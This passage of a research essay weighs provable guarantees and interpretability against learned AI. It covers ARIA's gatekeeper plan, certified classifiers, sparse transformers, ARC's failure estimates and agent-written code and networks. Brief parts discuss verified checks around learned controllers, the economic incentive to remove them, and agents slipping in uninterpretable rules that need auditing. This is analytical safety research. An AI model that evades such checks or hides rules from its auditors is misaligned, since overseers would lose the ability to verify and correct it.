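| 4 | £24.4m | £13.2m | £12.2m | £4.0m | Learned |

The constructed system improves every year and still loses in year 2.

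The guarantee might become more valuable, since a company that relies more on a system also loses more when it fails. If the guarantee is always worth 40% of the learned system's savings, it is worth £6.3 million in year 2, and the company keeps the constructed system for one more year. In year 3 the guarantee is worth £7.8 million, which is less than the £8.6 million it costs. At these growth rates, the gap eventually approaches the learned system's entire value, so the guarantee would have to be worth about that much. That could happen if the learned system were too dangerous to use without a guarantee.

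The result depends mostly on the two growth rates. If the constructed system also improved by 25% a year, the gap would be only £2.4 million in year 4, and the company would keep the constructed system even with the guarantee fixed at £4 million.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, tried to find an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* describes a search, begun in 2017, for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent. The researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas and kept the technical details private.

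MIRI was not trying to beat machine learning on efficiency or ease of use, and it warned that its methods would not be able to recognise cats in pictures any time soon. It wanted methods that could eventually apply as broadly as gradient descent. Its more immediate goal was "deconfusion", understanding ideas like optimisation well enough to reason about them without talking nonsense. It hoped to share that understanding with whoever built advanced AI.

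MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive.

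MIRI had no customers to lose, and its donors were still funding it, so commercial competition can't explain the decision. The pressure came from progress in machine learning, which limited the time MIRI had to finish its work. This fits the premise that human understanding advances more slowly than learned systems. But it is weak evidence, because MIRI was small, spending about $7.4 million in total in 2020, and its research was unpublished, so outsiders can't check why it failed. Some of the staff still thought they could rescue the project.

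### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework. The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI*, was to use the most capable AI models to build a "gatekeeper". For an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows:

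1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a definition of safe operation. People review every change.
2. Further training turns another copy of an AI model into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. A third copy searches for a proof that the chance of the controller causing an unsafe state is below a set limit.
4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof. Only a controller that passes may run the grid.

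Dalrymple anticipated the argument from competition. The plan quotes Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason not to hard-code a list of the things that exist in the world, and the programme would instead develop a general modelling language in which people and AI could write such lists for each task. Dalrymple also gave each part of the programme an objection to refute. The machine-learning track, with £18 million, had to refute the claim that training a provably safe system "wouldn't be economically competitive". It would train a controller for a complex simulated system and show that this controller performed better than uncertified ones and recovered better from accidents. The applications track had to refute the claim that "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead".

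An appendix extends the adoption condition to two rival developers. Each chooses either a safe design or a mainstream one. The safe design earns 16.9% of the mainstream design's value for ten years, after which the dangerous period is over and there is no further loss. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, the safe design keeps this share of the total value:

α = 0.169 × (1 − γ¹⁰) + γ¹⁰ = 0.66, where γ = 1/1.0533

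A mainstream design has a 50% chance of causing an accident that leaves both developers with nothing, compared with 0.6% for a safe design. A developer who chooses safety alone has only a 5% chance of winning the race, and losing to a successful mainstream rival leaves a developer with a tenth of the winner's value. The expected payoffs are:

| A developer's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
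|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by matching the other, so both would race if they expected each other to, but both would choose safety if they trusted each other, even though it costs them more than four-fifths of their income for ten years. This result depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident. If that chance falls below about 34% and the other numbers stay the same, the mainstream design pays better whatever the rival does. Dalrymple's plan therefore needed developers to agree that mainstream AI was very dangerous and to trust each other to avoid it.

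In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track before choosing a team to receive the £18 million. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so a special team to develop the necessary machine learning now seemed much less valuable. "We now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default", he wrote. He had therefore told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

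The programme has a new director, Nora Ammann, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis published in May 2026, assigns the £18 million to the programme's proof tools and says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to advanced AI. Under the plan, large numbers of AI agents would write software and other designs, along with proofs that they meet their specifications, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

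The machine-learning track was cancelled before it could compare safe controllers with unsafe ones, so the cancellation doesn't show that unsafe controllers win. It does support the premise about pace, since general-purpose models improved so quickly that specialised development no longer looked worthwhile. But the proof tools, which ARIA kept, become more useful as learned systems improve, because AI can now write many of the proofs and produces far more software than people can check.

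This leaves the programme dependent on learned systems. Ammann notes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### What a certificate costs

Programmes can change direction for many reasons, so it helps to measure the trade-offs of a guarantee directly. Researchers have spent about ten years building image classifiers that are provably robust to small changes in a photograph. In many trained networks, an alteration too slight for a person to notice can change the answer from "bicycle" to "car". A certificate proves that no alteration within a stated distance of the original photograph can change the answer.

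The usual way to get one cheaply, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, is to limit how much the network can magnify a change. The largest possible magnification is the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If the highest score is s₁ and the second highest is s₂,

certified distance = (s₁ − s₂) / (L√2)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second highest rises.

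Suppose "bicycle" scores 0.9, "car" scores 0.6 and L is 1. The certified distance is then 0.3/√2 = 0.21. If the network has ten layers and each can double a change, the best simple bound on L is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the certified distance shrinks to 0.0002, too small to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer so that it cannot magnify a change.

Requiring a layer to preserve distances restricts the network considerably. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a kernel sliding over a single channel, with opposite edges of the picture joined, preserves the distance between any two pictures only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. This rules out an edge detector with weights −1 and 1. The LipNeXt network instead shifts some channels by one pixel and then mixes the channels using orthogonal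 matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier certified networks and with ordinary networks from *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose. Scores count only the network's first guess for each photograph. The certified score is the share of photographs that the network labels correctly and would provably still label correctly if the photograph were changed by a distance of up to 36/255.

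| System | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023), 51 million weights | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (2025), 86 million weights | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026), 2 billion weights | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary networks with designs matched to robust ones (median) | 83.1% | None |
| Ordinary reference network | 93.6% | None |

LipNeXt misclassifies about 43% of photographs even when nobody has altered them. AlexNet, with 60 million weights, misclassified 37.5% of the 2010 test set. By this rough comparison, the best certified network in the table is still less accurate than the network that started the changeover in 2012.

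The certified distance is also tiny. In a colour photograph 224 pixels square, a distance of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or about a tenth of a level in every value. At a distance of 1, which allows about two-thirds of a level in every value, the same design has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%.

Much of this loss of accuracy comes from proving that a network is robust rather than from making it robust. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered photographs, gives no proof but reduces accuracy much less. *VanillaBench* finds that networks trained this way are about 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks with matching designs. One adversarially trained network correctly classifies 78.8% of unaltered photographs, and 62.1% after attacks that can change every colour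 value by up to four levels. In a photograph 224 pixels square, those changes can amount to a distance about 43 times as large as the one in the table. But a better-designed attack might still succeed, as happened with many earlier defences.

The gap is much smaller on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, a version of LipNeXt trained on extra computer-generated pictures reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary reference model. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a distance of 36/255. The results also depend on the type of guarantee. For an attacker who can change every colour value by up to eight levels, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 53.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% certified accuracy.

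Certified networks also benefit from more computation, because people design the constraint but training still sets the weights. On a set of 400 ImageNet categories, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This weakens the argument that designed systems must fall further behind. On ImageNet itself, the gap between certified and ordinary networks has been shrinking, partly because ordinary networks have little room left to improve.

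Meanwhile, ordinary models have moved on to harder tasks, such as answering questions about a photograph. They usually rely on transformers, whose attention layers can magnify a change in the input without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. So the gap may be shrinking on an old benchmark but growing on the tasks people now want AI to do.

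A different method, randomised smoothing, can produce certificates for any classifier. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p and q,

certified distance = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5, p at 90% and q at 10%, the distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong, and every photograph needs many runs of the classifier.

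*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which uses smoothing noise, reports 72.3% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 32.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) builds certificates from the features of pretrained networks. On CIFAR-10, it achieves higher certified accuracy than earlier methods without losing ordinary accuracy. Both results suggest that a guarantee requires a smaller loss of accuracy when it makes more use of what ordinary networks learn.

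Certificates also have limits that matter to buyers. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a network that mistakes a bicycle for a car can have a certificate for its mistake. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. The certifier had certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although researchers could find misleading images within the certified distance.

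### What readable circuits cost

OpenAI has measured the trade-offs of making a language model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has just a few connections, so a person has a better chance of following them.

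The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance above a set standard. What remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines the closing mark. Understanding a circuit took a researcher about a day.

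The researchers could use this understanding to predict failures. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They realised that a very long list should dilute the signal, and both the model and ordinary models of similar ability did make mistakes on long lists.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model costs £1 million in computing, a sparse one would cost between £100 million and £1 billion, so its readability would have to be worth at least £99 million to justify the extra cost. More efficient methods could reduce that cost, but the researchers think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

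They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is about the size of AlexNet. But for a fixed number of non-zero weights, larger models were both more capable and easier to read, so the trade-off improves with scale. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

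Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal signals and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's signals, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A future version might cover only one important behaviour, such as deception, and so need less computation than one that explained everything. As at ARIA, a designed system that could not compete with learned ones may still be useful for checking them.

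### Where the comparison with vision breaks down

In the adoption condition, G was zero for vision researchers because replacing SIFT with a downloaded network gave up no guarantee. Even a modest gain in accuracy was therefore enough reason to switch. We can't infer from their choice what an electricity company would do if the more accurate system might black out a city and the less accurate one provably could not.

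Vision researchers also gave up less understanding than it might seem. They knew HOG's formula exactly, but they could not see why a detector found a car in open water until HOGgles turned HOG's numbers back into a picture. If a constructed system let people predict its behaviour, its users would have more to lose by switching away from it. But people can read every formula in HOG and still fail to predict what it will do, and customers who know this may pay less for a system sold as readable.

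The comparison is weakest for proposals that put a check around a learned system. Suppose the water company uses the best learned controller, and a verified program blocks any action that might raise the pressure too far. The check costs £1 million a year and reduces the controller's value by 10%, because it sometimes blocks safe actions. In year 4, the total cost is £2.4 million + £1 million = £3.4 million, compared with £12.2 million for the constructed system, so a guarantee worth £4 million still justifies the check. If the guarantee's value grows with the controller's, the company never has a financial reason to remove the check.

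ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is working on something similar for the inside of a network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate, from a model's weights, how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for it to fail in a test. Developers would then train the model to reduce the estimate. They would keep their learned model, with what ARC hopes will be a "manageable alignment tax". So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than running them on random inputs, though this holds on average over many possible settings of the weights, not for every network. To use the method on a real model, ARC would need to describe the structure that training adds, which it does not yet know how to do.

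Checks can also become more expensive as AI improves. A verified program can approve only actions that its model of the world covers. Suppose a new controller learns to save money by paying factories to use water at night. If the program's model contains only pipes and pumps, it can't predict how the factories will respond, so it has to reject the plan. The check might then lose 30% of the controller's value instead of 10%. In year 4 the check would cost £8.3 million, twice the fixed value of the guarantee.

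A check is also easy to remove, because the learned controller is already running behind it. A company that abandons a constructed system has to buy and install another one. Even if the loss stays at 10%, the total cost passes £4 million in year 5, and a company that still values the guarantee at £4 million could save money by switching the check off.

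## Could AI systems do the engineering that people could not?

The argument from vision assumes that people design a constructed system, so the system improves only as fast as they come to understand the task. Coding agents may change that. A coding agent is a language model that can write a program, run it, read the results and revise it many times without help. If agents can invent and test features much faster than people, construction will also speed up as computing gets cheaper. As Segerie and Gédéon argue, the bitter lesson would then count less clearly against construction, because trying thousands of programs is a form of search.

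Jiayi Weng argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) that many hand-written rule systems were capable enough but took too much work to maintain. A rule added to fix one case breaks another, and after enough patches nobody dares to delete anything. An AI agent can rerun the old tests after every change, so rules that were once a burden may become worth keeping.

Weng had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to play video games using ordinary code and no neural network. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One early program scored 387. It kept returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a loop and no longer hit any bricks. The agent examined a recording, found the loop and added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly when the program hasn't scored for a while. That raised the score to 507. A fix for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further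 changes raised it to 864, the highest possible score.

The difficulty of maintaining hand-written programs explains only part of why hand-engineered vision fell, though. HOG gave a car and a patch of water similar descriptions, and more careful maintenance would not have separated them, so someone had to find a better formula. Weng doubts that agents can do this for photographs, and writes, "I cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python code" that solves ImageNet without a neural network.

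### Controllers, plans and games

The best results for agent-written code come from control, where a program reads measurements and decides what to do next. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write programs to control simulated fluids, in problems such as mixing and heat convection. The usual method is deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Garnier and colleagues gave both methods the same measurements, controls and number of simulations, and did not let the agents use neural networks. The written controllers matched or beat the best network in 10 of 13 problems. An engineer can read these controllers, which are made of parts such as filters, delays and feedback rules.

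Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested agents on simulated robot tasks, such as moving obstacles to reach an object. Each agent could experiment in the simulator until it had used $20 worth of computing. They then froze the agent's program and tested it on 100 new versions of the task. Specialists had already built planners by hand for 16 of the 28 tasks, which allowed a direct comparison.

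| Who wrote the program | Average success on the 16 tasks |
|---|---|
| Human specialists | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% |

On average, the agents' programs also needed about a tenth as much computation per problem as the planners. Some used manoeuvres the researchers had not seen in earlier work on these tasks. The programs did badly at sweeping or pouring many small objects, and on one sweeping task GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded only 3% of the time.

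Agents also do well against human programmers in open competition. Tsinghua University holds a yearly contest in which people write programs to play a new game. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) entered AI agents against 1,920 archived programs from twelve of these games. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six games, and no model came first in the other six.

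In Dorado, one of those games, players mine gold and recruit heroes. An agent running GLM-5.3, another language model, started in 41st place and finished second. Its largest gain, from 14th to third, came from spending upgrades on two heroes while protecting its mining income. Other changes dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and each time it went back to its best version. Agents did worse when the rules were longer, topping five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest.

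These results show that agents can do a kind of engineering that people do slowly. But Merler and colleagues' programs receive the exact position, shape and speed of every object, so they never have to recognise one. The fluid controllers likewise receive a short list of measurements. One version of Weng's Breakout program does start from pixels, but simple colour matching can find the ball, paddle and bricks because their colours are fixed. It could not find a bicycle in a photograph, because bicycles have no fixed colour that identifies them.

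Written programs also have an advantage when simulation is limited. Weng's game-playing code was far ahead of a standard learning method after about a million steps of play, but networks usually keep improving for much longer than that.

### Writing features for decision trees

LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations), a 2025 method, is closer to the old vision pipelines. A language model writes the features as short Python functions, each of which turns an image or a chess position into one number. A standard training procedure then combines these numbers using decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions such as "is feature 12 above 0.4?"

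LeaPR has two ways of collecting features. The first, F2, adapts FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly proposes programs after being shown some of the better earlier ones. F2 requests ten features in each of a hundred rounds. The second, D-ID3, grows a decision tree and requests new features where the tree's predictions are poor. If one branch of a tree for handwritten digits contains both fives and eights, D-ID3 prompts the language model for features that would separate fives from eights. In one such case, the model proposed counting the loose ends of the pen strokes. A five has loose ends, while an eight, made of closed loops, has few or none. D-ID3 keeps the feature that splits the group best and moves on to another branch.

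Either way produces up to 1,000 features. The final classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. For each set of small greyscale pictures, the table compares the best LeaPR result with that of a random forest that used the raw pixels instead of written features.

| System | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |
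| LeaPR | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Better of two convolutional networks | 98.8% | 90.9% |

The written features added 1.3 points on digits and only 0.2 on clothing. This may understate what the language model could do, since it received the names of the classes but no pictures. But these images are also among the easiest in computer vision. If 1,000 written features barely improve on raw pixels here, the method must get much better before it can handle photographs.

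LeaPR did better on chess, where the task was to estimate who is winning, with scores from Stockfish as the right answers. A model can also use its estimates to choose moves. A random forest given the raw board chose Stockfish's top move 14.5% of the time, and LeaPR raised this to 33.5% after training on 200,000 positions. A transformer with 270 million weights reached 30.3% after training on 50 million positions, 250 times as many.

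LeaPR's written features lead only until the transformer gets more data. With 500 million positions, the transformer chose Stockfish's move 58.5% of the time, while LeaPR's forests gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000. Learned features overtook HOG in the same way, although people rather than a machine wrote HOG's features.

LeaPR probably did better at chess than at clothing because people have written so much about chess. A language model's training text covers ideas such as passed pawns and king safety, and a chess position is already given as a list of named pieces. People have written down much less of what they know about recognising a shirt.

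Tables of data also come with named columns, and agents do well on them. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) repeatedly showed a language model labelled examples and asked it for the next rule in a set. The resulting rule sets were competitive with those from the best specialised rule-learning programs and often better, especially when examples were scarce. On text, they were much better.

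### Writing a network's weights

An agent can also write a neural network by choosing its weights in code instead of training them. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) told agents to do this and to keep every choice understandable. After each attempt, a fixed program scored the network, and the agent revised it. The agent could not use gradient descent or any other fitting procedure.

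Thirteen of the tasks had exact answers, such as multiplying, sorting and reformatting dates. Claude Opus 5.5 made two attempts at each, and all 26 networks scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. They mostly carry out textbook algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, for instance, one network repeats the step

(A, B) → (|A − B|, min(A, B))

Starting from 12 and 18, this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. The step needs only three units, and the network repeats it 1,000 times.

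The agent did less well with language, where no textbook algorithm exists. Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive looks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses a positive pattern when it follows a word like "not". On three of four language tasks, the networks scored well above a baseline of always giving the most common answer, but they scored below it on the fourth, which was deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

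Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, gave agents more freedom. They asked three language models to build a system that could answer four-option school science questions. The models saw only ten examples and could choose any structure. All three wrote thousands of facts as plain sentences and turned them into a table with one row per fact. Claude Opus 5.5 explained that this made "every number traceable to a sentence I wrote".

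For each possible answer c, the core of Claude's program computes

score = max over facts i of (kᵢ · q) × (kᵢ · o)

where kᵢ lists the concepts in fact i, q lists those in the question, and o lists those in the answer that are not already in the question. A fact counts for a lot only if it matches both. For the question "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the fact that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly gives "hollow bones" a score of 70. The best facts for the other three answers score between 13 and 22.

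| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Small transformer trained on 3,358 questions | 30% |
| Small transformer with weights written by Claude | 36% |
| Ordinary keyword search through Claude's facts | 48% |
| Claude's table, fifth version | 54% |
| Small pretrained language model, trained further on the questions | 82% |

The table is easy to correct. Deleting one fact from the first version changed about one answer in 3,530 on average. But in one of the transformers Claude wrote, deleting one line changed 38% of the answers, because this altered almost every weight.

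But the system is only six points better than keyword search, so most of its knowledge is in the sentences. Even the fifth version answered only 38% of the harder questions correctly. It can recall single facts but cannot combine several into a longer argument.

### Starting from pixels

Ok and Lee also asked Claude to write networks for CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes that Tramèr and Boneh used. Across eight designs, the networks classified 21% to 28% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A linear classifier trained on the fixed wave filters in Tramèr and Boneh's study reached 71%. Ok and Lee explain the networks' low accuracy by saying that a weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer can name.

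They then changed the input. DINOv2, a large network trained on photographs, turned each picture into a set of codes that stand for what it contains. Claude looked at five training pictures for each code, named the objects in them and wrote a table linking codes to classes. The table was right 96.1% of the time. Ordinary training on the same codes did about as well with just 100 labelled pictures, so the high accuracy is due to DINOv2. In this system the features were learned and Claude wrote the final classifier, whereas in older vision systems people designed the features and the classifier was learned.

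The most successful written vision model so far has a different purpose, which is to predict activity in people's brains as they look at photographs. Mehta and colleagues asked an agent to write code that computes features, then trained a simple regression to turn those features into predictions for each small region of the brain. After 600 rounds, the agent had an 865-line program that used 14 kinds of computation, including edge filters, colour contrast and the curvature of outlines.

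Mehta and colleagues tested the program on a second dataset, with different people and photographs. They compared the program with classical hand-designed features and with AlexNet, using the same kind of regression each time. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, so a perfect score is 1.

| Features | Early visual areas | Higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical features | 0.400 | 0.256 |
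| Agent's program | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet | About the same as the agent's program | 0.391 |

Early visual areas respond mainly to edges and simple patterns, and the agent's program predicts their responses as well as the 2012 network AlexNet does. In higher areas, some of which respond especially to faces or places, the program closed a little under half of the gap between the best classical features and AlexNet.

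Mehta and colleagues suspect the remaining gap comes from a lack of depth. The program runs many one-step or two-step computations side by side, whereas AlexNet builds features out of other features through several layers. They say that writing deep hierarchies without gradient descent is an open problem. LeaPR has the same weakness, because each of its functions works directly from the input and cannot use the others.

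AI agents may find it hard to write systems with many layers, for two reasons. Gradient descent calculates how every weight in every layer affected a mistake, while an agent sees only a score and has to guess which layer to change. The features in the middle of a deep network also often have no name, which makes them hard to write for an agent that works by describing what it wants. BagNets suggest that depth matters even for small patches of an image, because they need many trained layers to describe a patch well.

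More search might overcome this, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The brain model made most of its improvement in the first nine of 600 rounds, when the agent rediscovered filters that neuroscientists already used. Claude's science table improved from 51% to 54% between its first and fifth versions, while the cumulative cost rose from $29 to $144.

Better agents seem to help more than longer searches. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini raised LeaPR's best score on clothing from 83.8% to 88.5%. In the robot tasks, success rose from 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 95% with GPT-6 Astra, although Astra also ran at a higher effort setting. Construction may therefore improve as AI models improve, even if it does not scale well with computation for any one model.

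### Replacing parts of a trained network

If deep features are too hard to write from scratch, an agent could instead translate a trained network into code piece by piece. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine, for each word in a text, which other words to take information from.

Hayes and colleagues recorded where each head looked in a collection of children's stories. They showed a summary to a language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. To compare the real pattern A with the predicted pattern B, they used

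overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

with the sums taken over all pairs of words. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the previous word and 20% to the first word, and the program predicts 100% for the previous word. The overlap is then 0.8/(1 + 0.2) = 67%.

They wrote 1,664 programs, one for each head in four language models, for about $150. Programs often fitted other heads better than the ones they were written for, so the researchers matched each head with the program that fitted it best. The median overlap was as high as 70%. They then replaced heads in the running models with their matched programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests held up until 30% to 40% of the heads had been replaced.

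That amounts to much less than a third of a language model turned into readable code. Many of the easiest heads to imitate attend mostly to the first word of the text and may do very little. In one model, TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, and the programs had an advantage only after that. A program also replaces only the part of a head that determines which words it attends to. The trained weights that determine what information to take from those words remain, as do all the layers between the heads. A substantial fraction of heads had no program with an overlap above 60%.

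### Can anyone read the result?

Even if agents eventually write a good vision system, people may be unable to understand it. LeaPR's developers describe functions that are between 6 and 51 lines long. At 50 lines each, 1,000 features would come to 50,000 lines, more than three times the length of the whole Stockfish program when its evaluation was still hand-written. A person could read any one function in a minute or two, but the system's answer depends on how 500 trees combine the features.

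Readable features still help people find mistakes. LeaPR's developers trained a model to tell land birds from water birds, and it did worse on land birds photographed against water. For one bird it got wrong, two of the three most influential features were described as measures of vegetation, so the model was judging the background. The developers needed a statistical tool to find which features mattered in that case, but they could then read the explanation in plain English.

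Mehta and colleagues devised a way to test how readable a whole system is. Claude Opus 5.5 describes a finished model in at most 200 words, and a new session that has never seen the model tries to rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt models for the exact tasks all scored 100% again, and those for language lost about 1.4 points on average. The 865-line vision program scored 0.488 on the original dataset, and a version rebuilt from a 185-word description scored 0.451.

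Claude already knows how to sort a list, so some of these rebuilds would have worked without a description. Mehta and colleagues checked this by having other sessions build models without descriptions. For the exact tasks, those models had about 2,000 times as many weights as the originals, while the ones rebuilt from descriptions had less than twice as many. So the descriptions conveyed how the original models worked.

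On the language tasks, the predictions of the original and rebuilt models had a correlation of only 0.74, so the descriptions left out some of what the originals did. A description could omit a rare but dangerous behaviour and still score well on average. The test also shows that another copy of Claude can understand the description, which is easier to achieve than making it understandable to a person. Language models did much of the auditing too, and Mehta and colleagues warn that stronger agents will need continued checks in case they slip in rules that nobody can interpret.

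Stronger agents may also write simpler systems. Among the networks that solved the exact tasks, the smallest ones by Claude Opus 5.5 had a median of 166 weights, compared with 41,600 for the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5. Opus usually found a correct network early and spent most of its time shrinking it. Weng thinks written systems need this kind of tidying to last, because one that only grows eventually becomes "a big ball of mud".

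ARIA wants agents to write machine-checked proofs alongside their software. These proofs could let people trust code that is too long to read. People would have to understand the specification and trust the proof checker, but they would not have to follow the code. This would suit the water company's pumps, where the specification is a limit on pressure and engineers already have equations for the pipes.

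Proving programs correct would not help much with recognition. To prove that a program answers "bicycle" exactly when a photograph shows a bicycle, someone would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which photographs show bicycles, and that definition would already be a vision system.

### The same agents can train networks

Agents that write better features can also write better training code. The closest thing to a fair comparison between classical methods and neural networks is *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour. Cao and colleagues gave agents labelled medical images and a processor without a graphics card. In some runs the agents could use only classical methods, and in others they could also train neural networks from scratch.

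The score, called Dice, is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200 = 0.8. The table shows the average score of the best program for each task, along with that of nnU-Net, a specialised system trained on graphics cards.

| Tasks | Agents, classical methods only | Agents, networks allowed | nnU-Net |
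|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with flat images | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Four with 3D scans | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

On flat images, networks helped in all 22 direct comparisons, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. On one set of heart ultrasounds, the best classical program scored 0.749 and beat nnU-Net. On another, the best classical program scored 0.483, while the agents' best network scored 0.766.

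On 3D scans, the classical programs did slightly better on average than the networks, even though the agents had four hours to write the programs and eight for the networks. Training on 3D scans takes a lot of computation (nnU-Net used a median of 27 hours on a graphics card per 3D task), and the agents ran out of time to train their networks. Classical code therefore has an advantage when computing is scarce, much as hand-engineered features did when labels were scarce.

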